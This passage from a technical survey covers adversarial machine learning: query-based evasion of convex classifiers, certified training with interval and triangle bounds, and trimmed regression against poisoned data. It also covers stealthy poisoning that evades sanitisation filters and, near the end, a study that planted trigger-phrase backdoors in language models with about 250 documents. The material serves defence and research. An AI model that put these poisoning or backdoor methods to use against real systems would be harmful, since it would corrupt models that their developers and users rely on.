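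Convexity can also make an attacker's job easier. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) studied classifiers that divide the input space into two regions, at least one of which is convex. These include linear classifiers, convex polytope machines and detectors that accept everything inside a ball. The attacker has a malicious input that the classifier detects, and looks for the altered version closest to it in weighted ℓ1 distance that the classifier doesn't detect. The weights allow changes to some features to count more than others.

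They proved that the attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost, with the number of queries growing only polynomially with the number of dimensions and the number of binary-search steps needed for that precision. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore multiplies the queries by at most a roughly constant factor, whereas exponential growth would square them. The result holds whichever of the two classes is convex. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex region.

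The proof assumes that the classifier stays fixed and that the attacker knows its features, has one example it accepts, and can submit any point and see how it is classified. In the longer *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions won't always be realistic. A spammer can test messages by opening an account with a public email provider, but some combinations of features may not correspond to any message a person could write. The paper also considers costs based on other norms, but only ℓ1 has a guarantee that covers every level of precision and both kinds of convexity.

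The minimum cost of evasion can be high even when the theorem applies. If every undetected version of a malicious file requires rewriting half of it, the attacker's queries will only reveal that. A feature-convex network's certificate gives a lower bound on this cost. Without φ, the theorem applies to the same network, so an attacker with enough queries can get close to the true minimum under an ℓ1 cost. The defender should therefore assume that attackers will find the lowest-cost evasion, and judge a convex region by how far malicious inputs have to move to reach it.

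## Certified training with convex bounds

Adversarial training protects a model from the input changes its attack finds, but the attack can miss some. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MNIST. A PGD attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to make a small network misread a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found a version that the network read as a 2. Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that covers every permitted change at once.

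### Enclosing the reachable outputs

If an attacker may change an input x by up to ε, the network f can produce a whole set of outputs, known as the reachable output set:

$$Z_\varepsilon(x)=\{f(x+\delta):\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

The model outputs a score for each class. No permitted change to an input can fool the model if the correct class scores highest in every output that those changes can produce. This is hard to check because the network's layers turn the simple box of permitted inputs into a complicated, non-convex set of outputs.

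Certified training encloses the reachable set in a larger convex set, where the worst case is easier to compute. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure, it also does everywhere in the reachable set, which proves that no permitted attack can succeed. Training minimises the loss at the worst point of the enclosure, which pushes the whole enclosure to the correct side of the decision boundary.

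Training that shrinks the set of outputs an attacker can reach, without computing a bound that encloses the set, does not prove that a classifier is robust. *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks via Learning Confined Adversarial Polytopes* (Hamidi and Ye, 2024) uses gradient steps to find ten outputs near the corners of the set, then trains the network to pull them together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 50.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.37% for TRADES. The ten points can miss a corner, so these figures are estimates from attacks.

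### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives every number in the network a lower and an upper bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these bounds layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, a box with centre μ and half-width r becomes a box with

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Between such layers, most networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. IBP simply applies the ReLU to both bounds.

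Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one score, which answers "class A" if the score is positive:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad s=h_1-h_2+1$$

The input (3, 3) belongs to class A and scores 7. An attacker can change each coordinate by up to 2, so each can take any value from 1 to 5.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 6 and half-width 2 + 2 = 4, so it lies between 2 and 10. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and the same half-width, so it lies between −4 and 4.
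2. The ReLU units leave the first range alone and cut the second to between 0 and 4.
3. The lowest score combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 2 − 4 + 1 = −1.

IBP cannot certify the input because the lower bound is negative. But the true lowest score is 3, so no attack works. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs only at (1, 1), with the largest h₂, which occurs only at (5, 1), and no single input produces both.

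### The triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use a tighter enclosure that keeps the relations between layers. It treats the linear layers exactly and approximates only the ReLU units. Suppose that the number a entering a unit lies between ℓ and u. If ℓ and u are both positive, the unit passes a on unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. Neither case needs an approximation. If the range includes zero, the unit is "unstable" and its graph has a bend. The smallest convex region containing that graph is a triangle:

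$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le\frac{u(a-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

The first two conditions follow the two straight parts of the graph, and the third joins the graph's endpoints. Together they form a triangle that is looser than the ReLU but tighter than the interval box, which allows any output from 0 to u regardless of a.

In the example, ℓ = −4 and u = 4, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. The score is then at least x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1, which has a minimum of 1 at (1, 1). That is positive, so the triangle certifies the input. The bound is below the true minimum of 3 because at (1, 1) the triangle allows h₂ to be 2 when it is actually 0.

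All these conditions are linear, so linear programming can find the worst score, but solving a separate program for every image and wrong class would be far too slow for training. Wong and Kolter instead derive a valid, slightly weaker bound from a single backward pass through a modified network. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, they trained a network whose error rate is proven to stay below 5.8% under any permitted attack.

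A slower method, branch and bound, can remove the remaining gap by treating the two sides of each bend separately. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 2 + 1 = 3. If it is positive, the score is 2x₂ + 1, which is also at least 3. But k unstable units can produce 2^k cases, so researchers usually save this method for checking a network after training.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

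Every layer starts from the previous layer's bounds, so errors accumulate. Suppose a network takes the sum and difference of two numbers, then takes the sum and difference of the results. The two layers together double the original numbers, so the true half-width doubles every two layers, but IBP doubles it at every layer. After ten such layers, IBP's interval is 32 times too wide.

The triangles also get looser, because their size depends on ℓ and u. At a = 0, where the true output is zero, the triangle allows outputs up to u|ℓ|/(u + |ℓ|). This gap is 2 for a range from −4 to 4, and 20 for a range from −40 to 40. Wong and Kolter point out that loose bounds in early layers let a hypothetical attacker create values in later layers that no actual input could produce.

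### How the bounds lower clean accuracy

Certified training penalises the model for outputs that no attacker can reach. Suppose an attacker can lower an example's score s no further than 3, but the interval bound is −1. The loss log(1 + exp(−s)) is 0.05 at the true worst score and 1.31 at the bound. Training uses the loss at the bound, so it changes the weights to stop an attack that was already impossible.

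One such change is to halve the weight of h₂ in the score. This raises the interval bound to 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which certifies (3, 3). But if (6, −2) is an ordinary input from class B, its score rises from −3 to 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and the classifier now gets it wrong. Real training adjusts all the weights together and may avoid this error. But smaller weights, which narrow the intervals at every layer, also limit how sharply the network can distinguish similar inputs.

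Gowal and colleagues reduce the problem by training on a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the interval loss. They start with only the ordinary loss and ε = 0, then gradually increase both ε and the weight on the interval loss. The network adapts so that its interval bounds become fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method lowered the best proven error rate from 78.22% to 67.96%.

Training with intervals, the loosest bounds, tends to give higher clean and certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, according to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). This happens even though tighter bounds should penalise fewer impossible outputs. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and Balunović (2021) attribute it to the fact that tighter bounds can jump suddenly or react very sensitively when the weights change,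 which makes it hard for gradient-based training to find good weights.

### Comparison with adversarial training

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) compared four certified training methods with adversarial training, using the same network for both on each dataset. Robustness was measured with an extended version of AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies for both kinds of training are estimates based on attacks. The accuracies below are 100% minus the paper's standard and robust error rates. Each row shows one of the strongest certified methods for that setting. Fast IBP is a quicker version of interval training.

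| Dataset and limit | Certified method | Clean, certified | Clean, adversarial | Robust, certified | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Fast IBP | 98.5% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.5% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 0.75 | Wong and Kolter | 97.0% | 99.4% | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Wong and Kolter | 66% | 83% | 57.3% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Fast IBP | 46% | 76% | 32.5% | 30.2% |
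| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 72/255 | Wong and Kolter | 43% | 83% | 37.0% | 61.4% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 17 to 40 points lower with certified training than with adversarial training. Robust accuracy was usually lower too, although certified training did better against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and slightly better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy was up to 35 points lower on clean images and up to 20 points lower under attack. The paradox that looser bounds can produce better classifiers also has exceptions, since Wong and Kolter's tighter method outperformed the interval methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and under ℓ2 attacks.

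De Bartolomeis and colleagues suspect that unstable units cause much of the gap. In experiments with points on two concentric spheres, raising ε or moving the spheres closer together increased both the number of unstable units and the gap. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they could not vary the number of unstable units alone.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

An attack gives a loss no higher than the true worst case, while a valid bound gives one no lower. Most of the best recent methods train on something in between:

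- SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds for a small box near the altered input. In the example, a box of half-width 0.4 in the corner at (1, 1) gives a lowest score of 2.2, much closer to the true 3 than the full box's −1.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss.

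These compromises penalise fewer impossible outputs, but the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

Two methods from 2026 also use a "teacher", an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which matches the teacher's class probabilities instead.

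### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The table gives results under ℓ∞ limits. The retuned versions of older methods come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
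|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy and retuned SABR has the highest clean accuracy. The differences among the top four methods are small, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same method could reach half a percentage point. Results can also depend heavily on the setup. CC-Dist's certified accuracy was only 59.80% when the AD-CERT team ran it with their own teacher.

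Published figures are probably too high as well, because researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to make their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments using held-out training images to choose the settings, every method did worse at 2/255.

At 8/255, interval-based methods have made little progress. Retuned IBP, the oldest method in the table, comes within half a point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy. SortNet does better with a different kind of network, designed so that changing every input value by at most ε cannot move any score by more than ε. Such a change therefore cannot alter the prediction if the highest score leads by more than 2ε. Generated training images raised the certified accuracy of networks of this kind by up to 8 points, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

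### What a certificate guarantees

AD-CERT at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 65.08% and an accuracy of 68.39% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. De Palma's comparison of CC-Dist networks with their teachers shows how much wider this range can be after adversarial training. The certified figures below cover the first 500 test images.

| Network and limit | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
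|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CC-Dist, 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CC-Dist, 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The teacher's 1.2% means only that the verifier could rarely prove an image safe from attack within ten minutes. It does not show that an attacker could fool the network on nearly every image. Both networks have the same design, so making the network easier to certify lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255, in addition to the loss from adversarial training. The record of about 74% at 8/255 was measured using attacks and is not a certified result.

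A certificate shows that the model's prediction stays the same near an input, but not that the prediction is correct. Wong and Kolter suggest flagging a new, unlabeled input if its prediction might change within ε. This catches every adversarial example made by a permitted change to a correctly classified input, but it also flags some ordinary inputs.

Randomised smoothing, an alternative to convex bounds, uses noisy copies of the input to certify robustness. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty, and the method works best when perturbations are limited in ℓ2 norm.

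A certificate covers only perturbations of the stated norm and size. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255. Its accuracy was 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, which can move an image about 12 times as far in ℓ2 distance as the certificate covers.

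## Robust regression against poisoned training data

If an attacker has corrupted the training data, even a certified answer may be wrong. Robust regression is meant to limit that damage. Statisticians use the term for methods that tolerate some badly wrong data points, while optimisation researchers use it for methods that tolerate small errors in every data point.

### Turning regression into a classifier

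Regression predicts a number rather than a class. A developer can turn it into a classifier by labelling one class −1 and the other +1, fitting a line to these labels, and classifying each new input by the sign of the prediction. Ordinary regression uses least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals, the differences between the points' labels and the line's predictions.

Suppose the training inputs are −2 and −1, labelled −1, and 1 and 2, labelled +1. The best line passes through the origin with a slope of

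$$\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{2+1+1+2}{4+1+1+4}=0.6$$

so the decision boundary is at 0, halfway between the classes. An attacker now adds a single point at 8 with the label −1. The slope becomes −0.4/61.2, or about −0.007, and the line crosses the vertical axis at −0.19. Its prediction is negative for every input above −29, so the classifier puts all four genuine points in the negative class and gets half of them wrong.

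The new point has so much influence because its input is far from the others, a property statisticians call high leverage. The line has moved so close to it that its residual, 0.76 in size, is the smallest of the five. The largest residuals, about 1.20, belong to the genuine points at 1 and 2. A developer who removed the worst-fitting points would therefore remove genuine data first.

### Huber loss and the breakdown point

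Squaring makes large residuals very influential. The Huber loss, an old remedy from statistics, squares small residuals but grows only linearly beyond a threshold k:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le k\\ k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & |r|>k\end{cases}$$

The Huber loss doesn't help in the example. With any threshold k above 1.21, the fit is exactly the poisoned line, because none of that line's residuals reaches the threshold. As k approaches zero, the fit approaches the line that minimises the sum of absolute residuals, which predicts −1 everywhere. That sum is 4, compared with 7 for the original line. The Huber loss limits the influence of a wrong label, but not that of an extreme input.

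An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the true value. The average of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one bad value can move it that far. The median's is about 50%. One bad point can also break least squares, and it can break Huber regression if the inputs are unbounded.

Least trimmed squares does much better. It minimises the sum of only the h smallest squared residuals, which amounts to finding the h points that a line can fit best. If h is just over half the data, the breakdown point is close to 50%. In the example, keeping four points means comparing five possible subsets:

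| Point left out | Slope | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.089 | 3.64 |
| −1 | −0.057 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 3.00 |
| 2 | −0.016 | 2.98 |
| 8 (poisoned) | 0.600 | 0.40 |

The search leaves out the poisoned point and recovers the original line. With h = 4, the method tolerates one bad point out of five but not two, so its breakdown point is 40%.

A high breakdown point only guarantees that poisoning can't shift the estimate arbitrarily far. A limited shift can still ruin the classifier, as it did when poisoning moved the least-squares slope by only 0.61.

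Searching every subset is also impractical, because there are more than 10^20 ways to leave out 20 points from 100. A faster method, iterated trimming, fits a line, drops the points with the largest residuals, and repeats. Starting from the poisoned fit, it drops the point at 2. The new line has a slope of −0.016, and the point at 2 still has the largest residual, so the process stops with the poison still in the fit.

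### TRIM

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, turned iterated trimming into a defence called TRIM. The defender has to tell it n, the number of genuine points in the training set. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Choose n training points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute every training point's residual, including those of the points left out.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit the model.
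4. Repeat the second and third steps until the loss stops falling.

TRIM always stops, because the loss falls at every round and there are only finitely many subsets. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most. But it can stop at a poor solution. In the five-point example, TRIM reaches the right answer from only one of the five possible starting subsets, the one that already leaves out the poison. Running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss would make a poor solution less likely.

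Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee for the best possible subset. If the attacker adds αn points to n genuine ones, with α below 1, then the model fitted to that subset satisfies

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\le\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)\,\mathcal{L}(D,\theta^*)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, D′ is some group of (1−α)n genuine points, and the loss on the right is what training on clean data alone would achieve. When α is 20%, the factor is 1.25. The result holds without assumptions about the data or the attack, but it does not bound the error on the other αn genuine points, and TRIM may not find the best subset. In the example, the theorem limits the error to 0.13 on three of the four genuine points. The line on which iterated trimming got stuck has an error of 0.94 even on the three it fits best.

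The tests were more encouraging. They covered warfarin doses for patients, interest rates on loans and house prices, with 1,400 records each and poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. All values were scaled between 0 and 1, so no point could have the extreme leverage of the one in the example. The strongest attack used gradients to adjust both the inputs and the labels of its points, and raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7. Against lasso regression, which adds a penalty on the weights, it changed the predicted warfarin dose by 139% for the median patient at a 20% poisoning rate.

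TRIM brought the error to within 1% of that of the unpoisoned model. Older methods did much worse. Huber regression sometimes had more than three times the error of an undefended model. RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and looks for one with few outliers, still had 4.66 times the unpoisoned error in one case. These methods expect poisoned points to be outliers, but the attack created points that resembled the genuine data.

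### Trimming as a classifier

A year earlier, *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) had applied trimming to data with many features. The method relies on the genuine inputs lying close to a space with far fewer dimensions. It first looks for that space, using a trimmed fit so that poisoned inputs can't easily distort it, and then runs trimmed regression inside it. If the labels contain no noise and the method has found the right space, the attacker cannot change the model as long as genuine points outnumber poisoned ones. With noisy labels, the attacker can add poisoned points whose residuals look ordinary, and the possible error grows with the variance of the noise.

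The exact method needs a search over subsets, so Liu and colleagues also used an iterative version. They tested it on 18,000 internet domains that computers at a large company had contacted. The model predicted a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier labelled a domain malicious if its score was above 0.5. Apart from the scale, this is the same as labelling the classes −1 and +1 and setting the threshold at zero.

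The accuracy of ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights but does no trimming, dropped sharply after about 4,000 poisoned samples were added, or 22% of the size of the original dataset. The trimmed method stayed almost perfectly accurate until more than 10,000 were added, or 55%. Because the attacker in this threat model adds points to the genuine ones, most of the training data was probably genuine even then. The result is still impressive for a classifier, but the attack was a general one for linear models and did not target the trimming step.

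### What trimming costs on clean data

If no data is poisoned, trimming discards good data and makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, which is the precision of an estimate relative to that of the best available method. For normally distributed noise and a large sample, the median is only as precise as the average of a sample 64% as large. Least trimmed squares that keeps half the data has an efficiency of about 7%. Trimming less improves efficiency but lowers the breakdown point.

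Trimming also tends to discard the clean points most useful for placing the boundary. If a developer expects one poisoned point and trims the four clean points of the example to three, the best subset leaves out either −1 or 1, the two points closest to the boundary. The boundary then moves from 0 to about −0.29 or 0.29, and the classifier gets some ordinary inputs near zero wrong.

Trimming can also discard rare but genuine examples. Suppose the training set also contains a genuine point at 10 with the correct label, +1. The original line predicts 6 there, so the residual is 5 and the trimmed fit discards the point, even though the line classifies it correctly. Losing this point is harmless, but if a small group of genuine inputs follows a different pattern from the rest, trimming may discard the whole group, and the classifier then does not learn that pattern.

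*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies language models trained on pairs of answers, where a label records which answer a person preferred and an attacker can flip up to K labels. Its method, Trim-K, scores each pair by how far a flip could shift the training gradient and removes the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to identify which labels are false. The paper separates the remaining error into the bias from discarding clean pairs and the effect of any flipped pairs that survive.

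The bias that trimming introduces can cancel its benefit. Without a defence, an attacker who flips K of N pairs can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The paper's simplest bound for Trim-K includes that same quantity, to cover the bias, plus two more terms, so the bound alone gives no reason to prefer trimming. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that trimming helps most when the attacker concentrates on high-scoring pairs. They also offer a softer version that reduces the weight of such pairs instead of removing them, much as capped weights do in support vector machines.

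Trimming also requires knowing the number of genuine training points, or a bound on it, in advance, and the defender rarely does. Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to both TRIM and Liu and colleagues' method in *Closing the BIG-LID*. If the defender assumes too much poison, the method discards more good data, and if the defender assumes too little, it keeps some of the poison. Weerasinghe and colleagues' alternative first finds the training points that most influence validation error, then checks the distances from each to its neighbours for signs of poisoning, and gives suspicious points less weight.

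### Poison that passes the filter

Many defences for classifiers also remove suspicious points, but before training. These filters look for points with distant neighbours, a high training loss or unusual features. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such filters assume poisoned points are far from clean data. An attacker can get around some of them by placing poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours.

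Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built three attacks that evade a broad range of filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and of an IMDB film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks failed against the same filters. A filter that stops a published attack may therefore do little against an attacker who plans for that filter, as with defences against evasion.

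Trimmed regression is harder to evade in one respect, because a poisoned point must stay close to the fitted line to avoid being trimmed, which limits how far it can pull the line. The attacker can compensate by adding more points. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that this is often easy. For example, if the data come from sensors of the same model, a single flaw gives the attacker access to many of them.

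The attack maximises a combination of damage and stealth, and it gets past TRIM and other regression defences even when the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. In some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. TRIM's original tests, in which it stayed within 1% of the clean error, therefore measured its resistance to attacks that did little to avoid detection.

Researchers have proposed several improvements. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, address the risk of a bad starting subset. Their defence, Proda, draws many small random groups of points, fits a line to each, keeps the n points closest to each line and refits. It returns the result with the lowest error. If a fraction α of the data is poisoned and each group has γ points, the number of groups needed is

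$$\beta=\frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log\big(1-(1-\alpha)^{\gamma}\big)}$$

where ε is the accepted risk, here 10⁻⁵, that no group is entirely clean. When the poisoning rate is unknown, they suggest assuming 20%.

Each group must contain more points than there are features. With 5 features and groups of 6, about 38 groups are enough. With all 275 features of the house-price data, Proda would need about 6 × 10²⁷ groups. Wen and colleagues note that TRIM can take exponential time in the worst case, but their own method has a similar problem as features are added. They tested it with three to eight features.

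Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, which fits a model that estimates how uncertain its predictions are and rejects points according to where they fall within that uncertainty. Using it doesn't require knowing the poisoning rate. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned points. It still needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

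### Guarding against small errors in every point

In optimisation, robust regression usually means preparing for the worst errors within a fixed limit. It minimises the loss after an adversary has maximised it, as adversarial training does. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts this with least trimmed squares, which minimises the loss over both the weights and the choice of points, and so ignores points that fit badly.

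Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, worked out what this means for linear regression. Let X be a table with one row per training example and one column per feature, let y be the labels, and let w be the weights. The adversary can add an error Δⱼ to the column for feature j, as long as the length of Δⱼ in the ℓ2 norm is at most cⱼ. They proved that

$$\min_w\max_{\|\Delta_j\|_2\le c_j}\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2=\min_w\Big(\|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_j c_j|w_j|\Big)$$

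The errors change the residual vector by the sum of the terms wⱼΔⱼ, whose length is at most the penalty on the right. The adversary can reach this bound by pointing every term in the same direction as the existing residuals. Fitting against the worst errors is therefore equivalent to adding this penalty on the weights.

If every feature has the same limit, the penalty is the same as in the lasso, a method that sets many weights to zero. The lasso normally squares the first term, but this only changes how large the penalty has to be. A single ℓ2 limit on all the errors together gives a penalty on the ℓ2 norm of the weights instead. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports a similar equivalence for support vector machines with a penalty on the norm of the weights.

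On the four clean points, the penalty biases the slope toward zero, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.53 with c = 1 and to zero with c = 3. Errors of length 3 are enough to remove any relation between the inputs and the labels, so robust regression ignores the feature. The boundary stays at 0 for any c below 3 because there is only one feature. With several features, the penalty can remove those that are only weakly predictive, as ℓ∞ adversarial training does, and clean accuracy may fall.

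Xu, Caramanis and Mannor suggest choosing each limit from the probability that a feature's error exceeds it. That makes sense for noisy measurements, but the theorem doesn't cover false labels or inserted points. In the example with the point at 8, the slope is already almost zero, and a penalty would only shrink it further. The lasso models in Jagielski and colleagues' tests were also badly poisoned. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that a method which favours zero weights cannot be stable. A method is stable if changing one training example barely affects its predictions.

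### Adversarial training as a defence against poisoning

When a poisoning attack makes small changes to a large part of the training data, there may be no clean majority for trimming to find. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied attackers who alter correctly labelled images by at most ε each. Removing wrong labels doesn't help against this attack, which gives the network a misleading pattern to learn in place of the images' real content.

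Adversarial training has a simple justification here. If the attacker moved every image by at most ε, the original image is still within ε of the altered one. A model that is correct throughout the neighbourhood of the altered image is therefore correct on the original. Tao and colleagues express this as

$$R(f;D)\le R_\varepsilon(f;\hat D)$$

where D is the original data source and D̂ the altered one. Minimising the robust risk on poisoned data thus minimises an upper bound on the standard risk on clean data. The bound can fail if the attacker's changes are larger than the defender's ε.

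The experiments used CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, an earlier attack called L2C, and five new attacks. A "misleading" change makes an ordinary network favour a wrong class. A "helpful" change makes it more confident in the right class, so that a network trained on the changed images relies on the change. All figures are clean accuracy.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
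|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 82.84% |
| Misleading change to each image | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Helpful change to each image | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One misleading pattern per class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Even a random poisoning pattern, which took six seconds to make, left ordinarily trained classifiers no more accurate than guessing. Adversarial training kept accuracy close to its usual level in every case. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

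Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 9.4 points but raises it by 68.5 points on images altered to mislead the classifier. On these figures alone, it is worth using if the chance of such an attack is above about 12%. The loss can be much larger on harder data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that adversarial training lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% and did not fully restore accuracy on poisoned data.

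Attackers can also target adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poison that remains effective against it, including the TRADES version. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), another attack lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 32.79% while raising clean accuracy from 82.17% to 87.60%. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy would therefore see an improvement and miss the loss of robustness.

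Other poisoning attacks need a different inner step. The method in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) creates poisoned examples during training and adds them to the batches, so that the network learns to resist them. Ordinary adversarial training isn't a safe substitute, since Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which it made backdoor attacks worse. These attacks plant a hidden response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small mark on an image.

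### How much poison an attacker needs

A larger dataset is not always harder to poison with a backdoor, although the breakdown point and the poisoning rates in regression tests suggest that it would be, because they are fractions of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that had a trigger phrase immediately followed by random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents.

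The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data instead. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

A backdoor needs so little data partly because it barely changes the model's ordinary behaviour. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it. Kearns and colleagues' limit on how much poison is tolerable applies to the overall error rate, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. A developer who checks only test accuracy would probably miss the backdoor. A general loss of accuracy is easier to notice, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) points out that a customer who has someone else train a model would reject a model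 with that problem.

Poisoning a public dataset can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

The amount of poison needed also varies between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make CIFAR-10 networks misclassify particular aeroplane photographs as a chosen class by slightly altering 1% of the training images. Across 900 combinations of photograph and class, the average success rate was 79%. The attack worked every time for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17%.

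Photographs that a network trained on clean data classified correctly throughout training tended to be harder to attack. Defenders can measure how consistently each input is classified without running an attack, then give the most vulnerable inputs extra protection. Because vulnerability varies, an attack's average success rate overstates the danger to some inputs and understates it for others. A poisoning rate that seems safe on average may therefore be unsafe for the input an attacker targets.

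## How much accuracy the defences cost in practice

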